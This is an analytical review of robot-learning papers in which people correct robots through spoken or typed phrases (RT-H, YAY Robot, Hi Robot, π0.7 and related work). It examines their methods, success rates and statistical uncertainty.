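The paper's claim that RT-H outperforms RT-2 "by 15%" refers to the first column, where the success rate without corrections rises from 25% to 40%. That is a gain of 15 percentage points, or a relative increase of 60%. The difference is 32 successes against 20, which could partly be luck, but RT-H also predicted the actions in recordings not used for training more accurately, with an average squared error of 23.6 compared with 27.7 for RT-2. A version that produced the phrase and the action in a single answer succeeded about as often as RT-H, so the benefit seems to come from naming the movement, whether the phrase and action are produced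 together or separately.

When the researchers gave RT-H the correct phrase for each recorded moment, the error fell further, to 17.8. A good part of the remaining error therefore comes from choosing the wrong phrase, which a user can correct. Belkhale and colleagues describe success as "near perfect" when a person corrects the phrases during the attempt. Chen and colleagues' VLA similarly solved nearly every task when a person could change its command every two seconds or more. Neither result shows whether the effect of a correction lasts.

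The rise from 40% to 63% shows that the corrections persisted. If the researchers again ran 80 trials, the robot succeeded in about 50 instead of 32. In an example on the *RT-H* project page, the arm at first stopped short of a bowl. After training on corrections such as "move arm forward", it was better at reaching and moving the bowl.

Performance on one task got worse. The robot usually grasped the oatmeal packet, but then got stuck predicting "close gripper" and never lifted it. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that this phrase was slightly too common among the corrections. If so, this is a small case of overgeneralization, in which a correction that was right just before the grasp carried over to the moments after it. The displayed phrase made the fault easy to identify. The researchers expect that adding the follow-up correction "move arm up" would fix it.

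### Phrases compared with physical takeovers

The paper claims that learning from phrases beats learning from physical takeovers by 50%. To learn from takeovers, it uses Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), which Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* for tasks with a few difficult moments, such as inserting a pod into a coffee machine. In their system, a person watches the robot over the internet. When it gets into trouble, they hold down a button on a smartphone and move the phone to steer the arm, then let the robot continue. People tend to take over at the difficult moments, so the timing of a takeover shows where the robot needs help. Training draws half of its samples from the takeovers and half from the moments when the robot was in control. In simulation, this worked better than training on the same amount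 of full demonstrations.

Belkhale and colleagues also collected 30 corrected attempts per task for RT-2, this time with a person taking over the arm through virtual reality (VR) equipment. The 50% is the gap in percentage points between the final success rates, 63% for RT-H and 13% for RT-2. RT-H already led by 15 points before any corrections. Learning from phrases raised its success rate by 23 points, while the takeovers lowered RT-2's by 12. The researchers recommend comparing these changes, since the two policies started from different levels. The changes differ by 35 points, about a third of which comes from RT-2's decline.

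The baseline did worse after training than before, so it represents physical correction poorly. Belkhale and colleagues suggest that 30 attempts per task were too few, that one round of correction was not enough, and that the takeover movements were too different from those in the training data. Phrase corrections avoid the last problem because the robot's own policy produces the movements. The training mixture may also have contributed. The appendix describes the same recipe for both methods, so takeovers apparently made up 4% of RT-2's training samples, compared with half in Mandlekar and colleagues' work.

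The equipment used to give corrections could matter as well. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026), people corrected the same base policy with a keyboard, a VR controller or a new device, a second arm that the person moves and the robot follows. Training on corrections from the new device improved the base policy in most tasks. The paper describes VR controllers as tiring and hard to use for millimetre-scale work, which probably includes fitting a lid onto a jar.

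The experiment also changed both the type of correction and the model, since phrases were used to correct RT-H and takeovers to correct RT-2. Testing physical takeovers with RT-H would have separated the two effects. The labelling program could even have turned each takeover into phrases, which the researchers could then have used to retrain only the first query. The comparison favours phrases over VR takeovers when there is little data and only one round of training, but it is weak evidence against physical correction in general.

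### Tasks outside the corrections

After training the model on the corrections, Belkhale and colleagues tested the robot only on the eight corrected tasks. For the other tasks, they report that offline measures, which compare the model's predictions with recorded data, stayed stable. The corrections therefore probably did no serious harm there, but nobody tested on a real robot whether they helped. One model learned from the corrections for all eight tasks together, so we can't tell from the results whether corrections for opening the jar helped with closing it. Leaving one task out of the correction data would have tested this.

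The paper's generalization tests used RT-H before it had learned from any corrections. On objects missing from its training data, it succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 55% for RT-2. It could not complete entirely new tasks by itself. When it had to unstack cups or put an apple in a jar, it did the picking up, and a person then corrected it through the rest. These examples show that the phrases are useful in new tasks, but only when a user is there to give them.

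### What a direction cannot express

A user can tell RT-H to move its arm left, but the vocabulary has no phrase for the blue cup, for opening the drawer first, or for why the last attempt failed. The phrases don't specify distance or speed either. If the arm overshoots the bowl after "move arm left", the user has to bring it back with another phrase, which Belkhale and colleagues admit can be slower than taking over the arm. They say this is rare on familiar tasks but more likely on unfamiliar ones.

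More detailed phrases would give the second query more information about the right action, but would be harder for the first query to predict. The experiments show some sign of this trade-off. When the researchers replaced the phrases with 256 groups of similar actions, the robot did slightly worse on average but better on the two jar tasks. They suggest that the groups captured finer differences in movement, which helps with precise work, but were harder to predict across a wide range of tasks. Phrases that name objects, such as "grasp the object handle", would also be harder to label, because the labelling program uses only the robot's movements. Labelling them would require human annotators or reliable software for finding and tracking objects.

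By 2026, other models could do much of this labelling. Chen and colleagues used several models to turn 38,000 task descriptions into nearly two million commands, which included movement phrases, named objects and points in the camera image. When a person could use only one kind of command, movement phrases gave the best results overall, though pointing worked better for unfamiliar objects. The success rate came close to 100% only when the person could use every kind.

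Another option is to let the user speak freely and have a language model translate. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), a VLA writes out its reasoning before it acts. The user could interrupt once per attempt, and ChatGPT used the remark to rewrite the robot's reasoning. The paper reports a 48% increase in success on its hardest tasks, where the robot had averaged 32% without help. But the program kept the corrected reasoning for only five steps, and this experiment did not train the robot on it.

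Google DeepMind has kept the two-step design in later models. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) gives an example of a phrase the model generates while sorting laundry: "move gripper to the left so that it is closer to the clothes". Unlike RT-H's labels, this phrase includes an object and a purpose, but the model generates it for its own use, and no user is correcting it.

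## YAY Robot: retraining the part that gives the commands

RT-H's users could only choose from phrases about the arm's movements. YAY Robot, which Shi and colleagues published in the same month (March 2024), accepts free-form speech such as "use the sponge to open the bag wider". Like RT-H, it uses corrections only to learn which command to give. But in YAY Robot a separate network produces the motor actions, and corrections never change that network.

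The main test was packing a marker pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small ziploc bag. The robot has two arms and four cameras. The tape holder fits into the bag with about 2 mm to spare, and the sponge may need squeezing. The pen sometimes slides under the bag instead of into it, and objects get tangled in the opening.

### Stop, then a correction

Every four seconds, the high-level policy outputs a command such as "put the sponge in the bag", and the low-level policy turns it into joint positions for both arms. Suppose the sponge is about to catch on the edge of the bag. The user says "stop" (or "pardon"), then "use the sponge to open the bag wider". A microphone picks this up, and the program gives the sentence to the low-level policy in place of the high-level policy's command. As a rule,

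π(aₜ | oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ) = π_L(aₜ | oₜ, l_user) if the user has intervened,

π(aₜ | oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ) = π_L(aₜ | oₜ, l_H) otherwise.

Here aₜ is the action at time t, oₜ is what the robot senses at that time, l_user is the user's sentence, and π_L is the low-level policy. l_H is the command that the high-level policy rates most probable, based on images from the last few seconds. Both lines use the same low-level policy, and nothing in its input marks a sentence as coming from a person.

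The override is temporary, so without further training the robot would need the same correction next time. The program therefore saves the user's sentence with the camera images from that moment and from the two seconds before it, to allow for the user's reaction time. Because of those earlier images, the retrained policy should learn to give the correction slightly sooner than the user did. OLAF also goes back about two seconds, but to rewrite the robot's actions, which YAY Robot's correction data does not include.

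Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned the high-level policy on the original data and all the corrections so far, without changing the low-level policy's weights. People corrected the new version, and the cycle repeated, as in DAgger. The researchers ran three rounds for bag packing.

Freezing the low-level policy means that a bad correction can't damage the robot's motor skills, but the robot's aim doesn't improve either.

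### Choosing a command from a list

The high-level policy doesn't compose its own sentences. The revised version of the paper by Shi and colleagues explains that it outputs a vector v, which the program compares with the vector of every command in the dataset. A small pretrained language model, DistilBERT, supplies the command vectors. The probability of a command l is

P(l) = exp(cos(v, e_l) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(v, eⱼ) / τ),

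where e_l is the vector for l, the cosine measures how similar two vectors are, and the sum runs over all the commands. The number τ, which the network learns in training, sets how strongly the closest command is favoured over the others.

For example, suppose the cosine is 0.80 for "put the sponge in the bag" and 0.75 for "move to the left", all other commands have much lower cosines, and τ is 0.1. The probabilities are then about 62% and 38%, and the robot tries to put the sponge in the bag. If users keep saying "move to the left" when the scene looks like this, fine-tuning shifts v towards that command until it has the highest probability.

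The vectors also let the network treat similar commands alike. When Shi and colleagues replaced them with arbitrary numbers, one for each of 1,054 commands, the robot did worse and sometimes received unreasonable commands. Belkhale and colleagues got a similar result with RT-H.

A single image often fits several commands. With the scoop near a food container, "tilt the scoop down" and "go a bit higher" are both reasonable. The high-level policy therefore receives up to four images from each camera, taken one second apart, but none of the user's earlier words. If someone making trail mix says "I want more M&M's", the robot can respond immediately, but nothing in the retrained policy's input indicates whether the next person wants more M&M's too.

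### Teaching the robot to recover

A spoken correction is useful only if the low-level policy can carry it out, and preparing the policy to do so took far more work than giving the corrections. For bag packing alone, operators controlled the robot remotely to record 1,170 demonstrations, which were divided into 41,517 short segments, each labelled with a command.

To label so many segments, the operators spoke each instruction, such as "pick up the sponge," into a microphone and then drove the arms through that movement. Speech recognition transcribed the words, and software aligned them with the recording. This is much quicker than watching the videos afterwards and marking where each movement begins and ends.

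Operators used foot pedals to mark which commands were instructions and which were corrections, so that a program could remove the mistake before each correction. To test this filtering, Shi and colleagues trained a simpler policy, a single network without spoken commands, on the filtered and unfiltered recordings. With filtering, it put one item in the bag in 25% of attempts, compared with 10% without. It did worse with two items (0% against 5%) and slightly better at two of the three stages of the trail mix task. With 20 attempts each, the results differed by only one to three attempts, which is little evidence that the filtering helped.

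Some of the correction skills came from operators recovering from their own mistakes. But a robot makes different mistakes, so the researchers ran a partly trained robot and watched for moments when an operator wished they could tell it to do something, such as adjust its gripper slightly. Operators then demonstrated and narrated those movements for the next round of training.

By the time the correction experiments began, the low-level policy had trained on commands such as "wiggle", "shake the bag" and "rotate the gripper clockwise". The paper's conclusion describes verbal corrections as "the only additional supervision" behind the improvement, which is true of the retraining stage. But the corrections could work only because people had already watched the robot fail and demonstrated how to recover.

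### Results on three two-armed tasks

The second task was to scoop three ingredients, such as almonds and M&M's, into a bag without spilling much. The third was to pick up a plate and a sponge and wipe 12 sticky gummy bears off the plate. Shi and colleagues ran 20 trials of each task with each version of the system. In one version, a person could correct the robot by voice but not touch it. In the others, the robot worked alone.

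The researchers scored each task in stages, such as one, two and three items in the bag. Depending on the stage, live corrections raised success by 25 to 50 percentage points in bag packing, 30 to 45 in trail mix and 15 to 25 in plate cleaning. After retraining, success without live corrections was higher than the base policy's by 20 to 45 points in bag packing, 15 to 20 in trail mix and 15 to 25 in plate cleaning.

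The paper gives the base policy's success rates as numbers but shows the later rates only as bars in a chart. The table below covers the final stage of each task, and its later rates are the base rates plus the reported gains. A range means that the paper's text doesn't specify which gain belongs to which stage. The plate-cleaning row gives the share of the 12 gummy bears that the robot wiped off, not the share of successful attempts.

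| Whole task | Base policy | With live corrections | After retraining, no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag packing, three items | 0% | 25–50% | 20–45% |
| Trail mix, three ingredients | 20% | 50–65% | 35–40% |
| Plate cleaning, 12 gummy bears | 60% | 85% | 85% |

The figures for plate cleaning are exact because the task had only two reported stages. The robot already succeeded at the first stage, preparing the plate and sponge, 85% of the time, so that stage could improve by at most 15 points. The 25-point gain must therefore have been in the second stage, cleaning.

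The paper's introduction gives the improvement from live corrections as "from 15% to 50%" and the improvement from retraining as 15% to 45%. These figures appear to be the smallest and largest gains across the three tasks, not success rates before and after, because the base policy didn't score 15% at any stage. On bag packing, the robot started at zero.

Shi and colleagues also report an average gain of 20 points from retraining. The chart labels this average as final task performance. If that label is correct, the bag-packing gain must be near the bottom of its range, and the retrained robot packed all three items in only about one attempt in five.

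The retrained policy fell furthest short of live corrections on the trail mix task, possibly because the robot can't undo a spill. A person can see that the scoop is at a bad angle and speak up before the robot pours, while the policy has to learn to recognize from images that a spill is about to happen.

### How much a 20-point gain means after 20 trials

Suppose one version of the robot succeeds in 8 of 20 attempts and another in 12 of 20, a gain of 20 points. The standard error of the difference is

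√(0.4 × 0.6 / 20 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 20) ≈ 0.155,

or 15.5 points. The 95% confidence interval is about twice that in each direction, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 50.

This calculation doesn't apply to plate cleaning, where the scores are shares of gummy bears removed. The paper doesn't report how much those shares varied from plate to plate, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 60% to 85% could be luck. The 45-point gain in bag packing is hard to explain by luck. It means either 13 successes instead of 4 or 9 instead of none, and in both cases a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

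Each version had 60 trials across the three tasks, and the average gain of 20 points has a margin of error of at most about 14 points either way, even if every plate ended up either completely clean or not cleaned at all. Retraining very probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain, and the results for single tasks are weaker than the paper's wording suggests. These margins account only for chance variation between trials. A second training run on the same data might have produced a better or worse policy.

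### Hundreds or thousands of corrections

The correction data for bag packing contained 2,028 segments with 120 different commands, so each command appeared about 17 times on average. Trail mix had 292 segments with 36 commands, and plate cleaning had 348 with 27. The correction data was only 4% to 11% of the size of the original data, but it still required many spoken corrections for a single household task.

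The robot's behaviour after retraining is good evidence that corrections can persist when people repeat them many times in similar situations. It doesn't show that a single correction has a lasting effect, which is what DROC's notes are meant to achieve. In their revised paper, Shi and colleagues say they may have collected more corrections than they needed, because lab visitors played with the robot and the evaluations continued for months. Bag packing improved with each round of retraining, but the researchers didn't test how few corrections would have been enough.

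Neither the people who gave the corrections nor those who recorded the demonstrations had a background in computer science or robotics, and they were apparently the same people. If so, they knew which phrases the robot had learned and would naturally have used them. A newcomer might word the corrections differently. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) describes the language in robot training data as substantially narrower and more repetitive than ordinary language. LILAC replaced an unfamiliar sentence with the nearest one from its training data, but YAY Robot passes the user's words straight to the low-level policy. The YAY Robot paper doesn't measure how well that policy follows wording it has never seen.

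### What the retrained policy did differently

Before retraining, the high-level policy mostly commanded the next step of the task and rarely gave corrections, although its training data contained many. Afterwards, it gave commands to "open the gripper wider" before a second attempt at a grasp, to rotate the right gripper before inserting an object, and to "wiggle" when something got tangled. In the plate-wiping task, it directed the sponge to the left, right and bottom more often, and the robot wiped a larger area.

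The robot already knew how to make all these movements, and it learned when to use them. Two changes in the data could explain this. The corrections came from the robot's own mistakes, which look different from an operator's, and they made corrective commands more common in the training data. A useful control would have been to retrain the base policy with more weight on the corrective commands from the original demonstrations. If that had produced half of the gain, that half would not have depended on users' corrections.

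Plate cleaning is also an easy test of a policy's judgement, because extra wiping rarely does harm. A policy could score well by ordering it every time, without detecting which gummy bears were left. Bag packing is a harder test, because shaking the bag or opening the gripper at the wrong moment can drop an object.

### A fixed script and GPT-4V

Shi and colleagues also tested other ways of choosing the commands while keeping the same low-level policy. The simplest was a fixed script, the best sequence of commands they had seen the robot follow. It did up to 30 points worse than even the base policy. A script moves on to "put the sponge in the bag" whether or not the robot is holding the sponge, so a single missed grasp ruins the attempt.

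A single network trained to go directly from images to actions, without spoken commands, also did worse in most cases. It put one item in the bag 25% of the time, compared with 65% for the base policy, and neither ever packed all three items. The single network finished the trail mix 5% of the time, compared with 20% for the base policy. On plate cleaning, the difference was only five percentage points. A separate high-level policy seems to help with long tasks even before anyone corrects it, though it helps less with short ones.

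The third alternative was GPT-4V, a VLM from OpenAI that was among the best available at the time. Its prompt described the task and cameras, and listed the 50 most useful commands, including corrections. Every four seconds, the model received new images from all four cameras and picked a command.

GPT-4V started sensibly with "pick up the bag", but it usually went wrong after two or three commands. In one example, 12 seconds into the task, it described the sponge as already picked up and chose "put the sponge in the bag", but the sponge was still on the table, well away from the gripper. In a similar test with one camera, the researchers typed that the robot had not picked up the sponge yet. GPT-4V then chose "lower the gripper", which was impossible because the gripper was already touching the table. At other times it gave the command to release the sponge while most of the sponge was outside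 the bag.

The researchers suspected that four camera views at once might confuse GPT-4V, so they tried a single front view and then phone photos taken from the clearest angle. GPT-4V made the same kinds of mistake. They concluded that VLMs without training on robot data were not reliable enough to choose a robot's commands. The errors look like failures to see where things are, since its plans would have been reasonable if the sponge had been in the gripper. But the experiment compared a model with no robot training to one trained on over a thousand demonstrations of this exact task, so it doesn't show that a VLM is a worse starting point. Shi and colleagues suggested fine-tuning a VLM in the same way, and *Hi Robot* (2025) later trained one as its high-level policy on robot recordings and invented dialogue.

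The result is also specific to a 2023 model. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), Anthropic's much newer Fable 5 plans long tasks in simulation and writes the instructions for a smaller robot policy. It writes the whole sequence at the start, and a separate program checks the robot's progress and passes on the next instruction when a step is complete. The researchers divided the work this way to avoid querying a slow model often. Because the instructions come from the original plan, this setup doesn't test whether Fable 5 can notice a mistake in the images and choose a correction within seconds, the skill GPT-4V lacked.

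### Commands the robot cannot follow

The robot's performance with live corrections is a rough upper limit for this kind of learning, because a high-level policy that imitates a person is unlikely to succeed where the person's own corrections fail. Even with live corrections, the robot failed to pack all three items at least half the time. Shi and colleagues point out that the retrained policy was not far below this limit, and conclude that further progress has to come from a better low-level policy.

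If a user tells the robot to "fold the edge of the bag outwards" and no operator has ever demonstrated that movement, the low-level policy will probably produce a different one. The program still saves the sentence with the images. After enough repetitions, the high-level policy will learn to give the command at the right moment, but the robot still won't be able to fold the bag. Someone would have to demonstrate the movement by remote control and retrain the low-level policy, or use a method such as OLAF that changes the motor actions.

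The high-level policy's list of commands limits which corrections can persist after retraining, because the policy can only select a sentence already in its dataset. Unlike a language model, it cannot combine "rotate the tape holder" and "move lower" into a new command for an unfamiliar object.

"Open the gripper wider" would be just as useful for picking up a cup, but the experiments don't show whether the retrained policy would give that command in tasks where people hadn't corrected the robot.

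A broader low-level policy allows the same method to work on a new task. *π0.7* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) presents a robot model that can follow varied instructions in unfamiliar surroundings. When asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not been taught, the robot made a few false starts and didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After several such sessions, the company fine-tuned a high-level policy on the person's instructions, and that policy then generated the steps by itself, without anyone having to demonstrate the task by remote control. This worked only because the low-level policy could already follow each step when a person described it.

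## Hi Robot: corrections interpreted by a vision-language model

When a user interrupted YAY Robot, the program passed their words straight to the low-level policy. This works for "move to the left", but not for "that's not trash", which names no movement and makes sense only if you can see what the robot is holding. Hi Robot, which several of the same researchers published in February 2025, puts a VLM between the user and the low-level policy to work out what the robot should do in response to such remarks. Most of the team worked at Physical Intelligence, which later built π0.7, and some were also at Stanford or Berkeley.

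### From a remark to a command

Hi Robot uses two models, both built on PaliGemma, a VLM with three billion weights. The high-level policy takes the camera images and the user's words and writes a short command. The low-level policy, a VLA called π0, turns this command into motor actions. In symbols, the two steps are

p_high(c | I, u) and p_low(A | I, c, q),

where I is the set of current images, u is what the user said or typed, c is the command, q is the position of the robot's joints and gripper, and A is the next short run of actions. The user's words appear only in the first step.

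In one example, a user asks the robot to clear "only the trash, but not dishes" from a table. The high-level policy outputs "pick up plastic bowl", and the arm lifts the bowl. The user says "that's not trash". Speech recognition turns this into text, and the program immediately queries the high-level policy again with the text and new images. The images show the bowl in the gripper, so the policy can infer what "that" refers to. It outputs "open gripper", π0 puts the bowl back down, and the robot moves on to a chip bag.

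The high-level policy can also write a reply for the user. After "no, not that" in a similar scene, it produced "Sorry!" along with the command to open the gripper. The program removes the reply from the command and plays the reply through a speech synthesizer.

With RT-H, the user would have had to work out that the gripper should open and then type that, whereas Hi Robot's users can just say what is wrong. The program also queries the high-level policy once a second when nobody is speaking, so a better command may replace a bad one after only a second.

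### How long a correction stays in force

Once the robot has finished acting on the remark, the user can signal it to resume the previous command. This is similar to LILAC's button.

The published formula includes the current images and the user's words, but no record of earlier remarks or commands. If the user sends the robot back to clearing the trash while the bowl is still on the table, nothing in the formula would stop the high-level policy from mistaking the bowl for trash again. *Hi Robot* doesn't explain exactly how the program combines a new remark with the original request, so the working system may keep more than the formula shows. The robot did leave the bowl alone in the example, but one example isn't enough to tell how reliably it would do so.

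The paper does not describe storing corrections after the episode or retraining on them, so a user allergic to pickles would have to mention the allergy again for the next sandwich.

### Inventing the user's side of the conversation

YAY Robot learned from corrections that people had given to a real robot, over 2,000 of them for bag packing alone, but Hi Robot's training data contains no real corrections. The researchers started with recordings of people driving the robot through whole tasks by remote control. They divided these into skills lasting one to three seconds, with labels such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". A program also extracted small movements from the recorded actions and gave them labels such as "move the right arm to the left", much as RT-H's labelling program did.

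For each skill, a large VLM then wrote something a user might have said just before it, along with the robot's reply. The VLM received the camera images, the skill's label and the labels of the earlier skills in that recording. For "pick up the lettuce", it might write the user's remark as "Can you add some lettuce for me?" The prompt specified different types of remark, including corrections that depend on the scene, instructions about what not to do, and constraints such as a special diet.

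The high-level policy then learned the reverse mapping, from the images and the invented remark to the label. This can also teach it what to avoid. The VLM might write "I'm lactose intolerant" for a step in which the robot picks up lettuce or bread, but it should never write this for a step in which the robot picks up cheese. Over many examples, the high-level policy can learn not to choose cheese after this remark, even though nobody recorded a sandwich being made for a lactose-intolerant person.

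This method takes less human effort than having people correct a robot for months. The VLM can generate many remarks for the same recording, including ones that nobody has said to the robot. It also adds general knowledge, for example that someone who wants "something sweet" might like chocolate.

The main risk is that real users talk differently from the invented remarks. The VLM is given the robot's next action before it writes the remark, so every invented remark has a suitable response among the recorded skills. Real users ask for things the robot can't do, call objects by the wrong name or change their minds halfway through a sentence. The researchers asked for replies that clarify a request or handle an error, which may cover some of these cases. But they don't compare the invented remarks with what people say to a robot, or report how many of the remarks they used. They acknowledge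 that getting useful examples took some prompt engineering.

The high-level policy also learns about the robot's abilities only from these examples and receives no report on whether π0 completed a command. If a user asks for a movement that π0 can't perform, the high-level policy may keep issuing that command.

### Results on three tasks

The researchers tested the systems on three tasks: clearing a table, making a sandwich with up to six ingredients, and collecting groceries from a shelf with a mobile two-armed robot. They trained a separate high-level policy for each task. Every system had 20 trials per task, and the person scoring them didn't know which system was running.

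Instruction accuracy is the share of the high-level policy's commands that fit both the user's request and the scene. Task progress is the share of objects that end up where they should. The table gives both as percentages, with instruction accuracy first. The scores come from Physical Intelligence's *Teaching Robots to Listen and Think Harder* (2025), a web page that accompanies the paper.

| Task | π0 alone | GPT-4o giving commands | Hi Robot | Human expert giving commands |
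|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing a table | 36 / 61 | 35 / 63 | 74 / 77 | 100 / 82 |
| Making a sandwich | 34 / 42 | 13 / 56 | 83 / 80 | 100 / 92 |
| Collecting groceries | 39 / 28 | 41 / 72 | 72 / 85 | 100 / 93 |
| Average | 36 / 44 | 30 / 64 | 76 / 81 | 100 / 89 |

Hi Robot's average instruction accuracy was 46 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's. With 60 trials per system, chance variation between trials could account for at most about 16 points of that lead. Its lead in task progress was 17 points, barely above that maximum.

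On average, Hi Robot's task progress was only 8 points lower than when a human expert typed the commands, even though about a quarter of Hi Robot's commands were wrong. Many of these mistakes probably did little harm, either because π0 did something sensible anyway or because a better command followed a second later. GPT-4o's results also suggest this, since only 41% of its commands in the grocery task were right, yet 72% of the objects ended up in the right place.

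The accuracy scores for π0 alone are less comparable because it writes no commands, so the evaluator had to guess from its movements which action it was attempting. π0 tended to repeat behaviors from its training, such as clearing everything off the table, and did not respond to remarks made during the task.

GPT-4o's prompt listed the robot's most common skills and included instructions to choose among them, but the model still produced commands such as "pick up bermuda triangle". It also commanded the robot to pick up new objects when the gripper was already full, much like GPT-4V in the YAY Robot experiments. GPT-4o is a 2024 model and was not trained on the robot's recordings, so its scores are weak evidence of what a newer or fine-tuned general-purpose model could do.

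Hi Robot's scores combine requests made at the start, such as "can you make me a vegetarian sandwich?", with remarks made during the task. The paper gives no separate figure for the remarks, so the results don't show how often Hi Robot followed a correction. A system could handle corrections badly and still get a good average by doing well on the initial requests.

The test remarks listed in *Hi Robot* also cover a narrow range. "Leave it alone", "that's all, no more" and "I also want some KitKat" all concern which objects the robot should handle. None corrects a movement, as a user does in the paper's introduction by telling the robot to get lower or it will keep missing. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the kind of correction OLAF and RT-H were built for.

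### What the invented remarks contributed

The researchers also trained a high-level policy on the same recordings without the invented remarks. According to *Hi Robot*, this policy's average scores were lower than the full system's, apparently by 46 points for instruction accuracy and 39 for task progress. This puts it at about 30% for instruction accuracy, no better than GPT-4o, and about 42% for task progress, slightly worse than π0 alone. When the user had asked it to clear only the trash and only dishes were left, this policy told the robot to pick up a bowl, whereas the full system announced that all the trash was gone.

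Another version trained π0 directly on the invented remarks, with no high-level policy. It scored about 42% and 62%, which is 34 and 19 points below Hi Robot. The remarks therefore seem to have improved π0's task progress by about 18 points without a second model, but its instruction accuracy by only 6. Most of the improvement in accuracy required both the remarks and the separate step of writing a command.

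The paper describes the version without invented remarks as a more advanced form of YAY Robot. That description is generous, because YAY Robot learned from thousands of real corrections and this version learned from none. The experiment shows that training on invented remarks is far better than training on no remarks. Testing whether invented remarks can replace real ones would have required a third version, trained on corrections from people.

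The training and test data also overlap somewhat. The paper uses "Can you get me something sweet?" as an example of an invented remark, and the same sentence is among the test requests for the grocery task. "I'm allergic to pickles" is close to the dietary remarks the researchers describe generating. The test would have been more convincing if the remarks had come from people who knew nothing about the training data.

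### Memory within a task

Physical Intelligence has since added a memory to its models. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) trained a high-level policy to write a running summary of what the robot has done, alongside each new command. For example, after the robot picks up a bowl, the policy adds this to a summary that already mentions putting a plate away and moving to the counter. The low-level policy also receives camera images from up to the last 54 seconds.

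This let robots do tasks that require up to 15 minutes of memory, such as cleaning a kitchen. In tests with ten attempts per task, removing either the summary or the recent images made the robot clearly worse. In a simpler test, a person hid an object in one of four drawers. A policy without memory opened the right drawer 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, while the policy with memory did much better.

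The summary is not designed to hold corrections, though. To create its training examples, a language model summarized lists of completed and failed steps, with instructions to keep only what the robot would still need. The summary usually leaves out failed attempts because the researchers found that keeping every repeated command confused the policy.

Torne and colleagues used physical corrections to teach a robot to learn from a mistake it had just made. When the robot failed to pick up a chopstick from a table at an unfamiliar height, a person took over and demonstrated a better grasp. The researchers fine-tuned the policy on recordings of these corrections and kept the failed attempt in its memory during training. The robot then learned to adjust its grasp after a miss. A policy without memory benefited much less from the same corrections because it had no record of which grasp it had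 already tried. Spoken corrections might also work better with this kind of memory, but the experiment didn't test them.

The memory covers a single episode. Torne and colleagues leave memory that lasts "weeks, months, or years" to future work. Torne's slides for a robotics conference later that year, *Short and Long-Term Memory as an Essential Ingredient for Long-Horizon Manipulation* (2026), still list longer memory and better adaptation within a task among the open problems.

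### Coaching π0.7

π0.7, from April 2026, includes the image memory from MEM. The company's air-fryer video is a demonstration, but the paper also reports measured results. On three kitchen tasks (loading an air fryer, emptying it and toasting a bagel), π0.7 did much better under step-by-step coaching than the company's earlier models, which mostly failed to follow the coach. Physical Intelligence also tested the robot working alone after fine-tuning on the coaching, and it roughly matched its performance with a live coach on all five tasks tested. The paper shows these results only as bars in a chart.

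This is evidence that spoken guidance can persist, but it has the same limitation as YAY Robot's results, because the robot repeated the tasks people had coached it on. Most of the guidance also told the robot what to do next, such as "open the air fryer", rather than correcting a mistake. The guidance persisted only because engineers ran another round of training.

It is also hard to tell how new the coached tasks were. After a long search through the training data, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with related recordings from a public dataset. The movements in these recordings looked quite different from those in the test, but the low-level policy may still have needed less help than the word "unseen" suggests.

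π0.7 also uses recorded mistakes in a new way. OLAF rewrote the actions that led to a mistake, and YAY Robot's researchers cut them from the demonstrations. For π0.7, people marked the segments in which the robot made a mistake and rated each recording's quality from 1 to 5. The model receives these labels during training, so it can learn from poor recordings without treating them as examples to copy. When the robot is working, the program always sets the quality to 5 and the mistake label to "false". In a laundry test, adding lower-quality recordings improved the model when it had labels for quality and speed, but could make it worse without them. These labels tell the model that something went wrong, but not what the robot should have done instead.

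In October 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a test version of a service that lets customers upload data and fine-tune its models for their own robots. A customer could use it to make spoken corrections last, but someone would first have to turn them into training data.

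## Corrections to where a robot goes

Most of the robots discussed so far have been arms that handle objects within reach. A robot that moves through a building can also take the wrong door, pass too close to someone or head for a blocked corridor. *BUDD-e* (2025) describes a guide robot for blind and visually impaired people. Users found the route easy to follow, but the trials also showed that they needed a way to change it, perhaps by voice or keyboard.

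Many indoor robots plan over a map on which every possible path has a cost, and take the one with the lowest cost. Software can change that choice by closing off an area, raising the cost of passing near people or setting a new goal, all without retraining a network. Some corrections can also be stored on the map. A doorway, unlike the drawers in DROC's notes, stays where it is, so a note attached to its position still applies next week, wherever the robot starts from.

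The reason for the correction "not that door" determines how widely it applies, as with "move a bit to the left", and also how long it applies. If the room behind the door is private, the robot should avoid that door on every route. If the robot has just brushed past a person standing there, the correction is about how the robot moves and applies at every door. If a cart is blocking the way, the robot should use the door again once the cart has gone.

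Some systems use corrections only to fix the current trip. The wheeled robot in *Language-guided Robust Navigation for Mobile Robots in Dynamically-changing Environments* (Simons, Liu and colleagues, 2024) asks a person for help when a change in its surroundings would significantly alter its path. The program matches the answer to labelled features on a map and turns it into a nearby waypoint. In *I2EDL* (2024), the robot follows written directions, asks the user about any word that seems wrong, and continues once the user supplies the right one.

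### A place to avoid

An expensive rug is hard for a robot to avoid without being told, because it is flat and mapping software treats it as free floor. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, let a user close off such places with a sentence like "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". An object detector takes the camera image and the user's words and draws boxes around whatever matches. The camera also measures depth, so the program can project the boxes onto the floor. The forbidden area then becomes

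Fₜ₊₁ = Fₜ ∪ Bₜ,

where Fₜ is the area forbidden so far, including the obstacles already on the map, and Bₜ is the newly marked patch of floor.

Another program calculates the positions and headings from which no steering could keep the robot out of the forbidden area. In simulation the robot can't go slower than 0.1 m/s, so it needs a little room to turn away. The usual planner controls the robot until it is about to reach one of those positions and headings, and then the safety program takes over.

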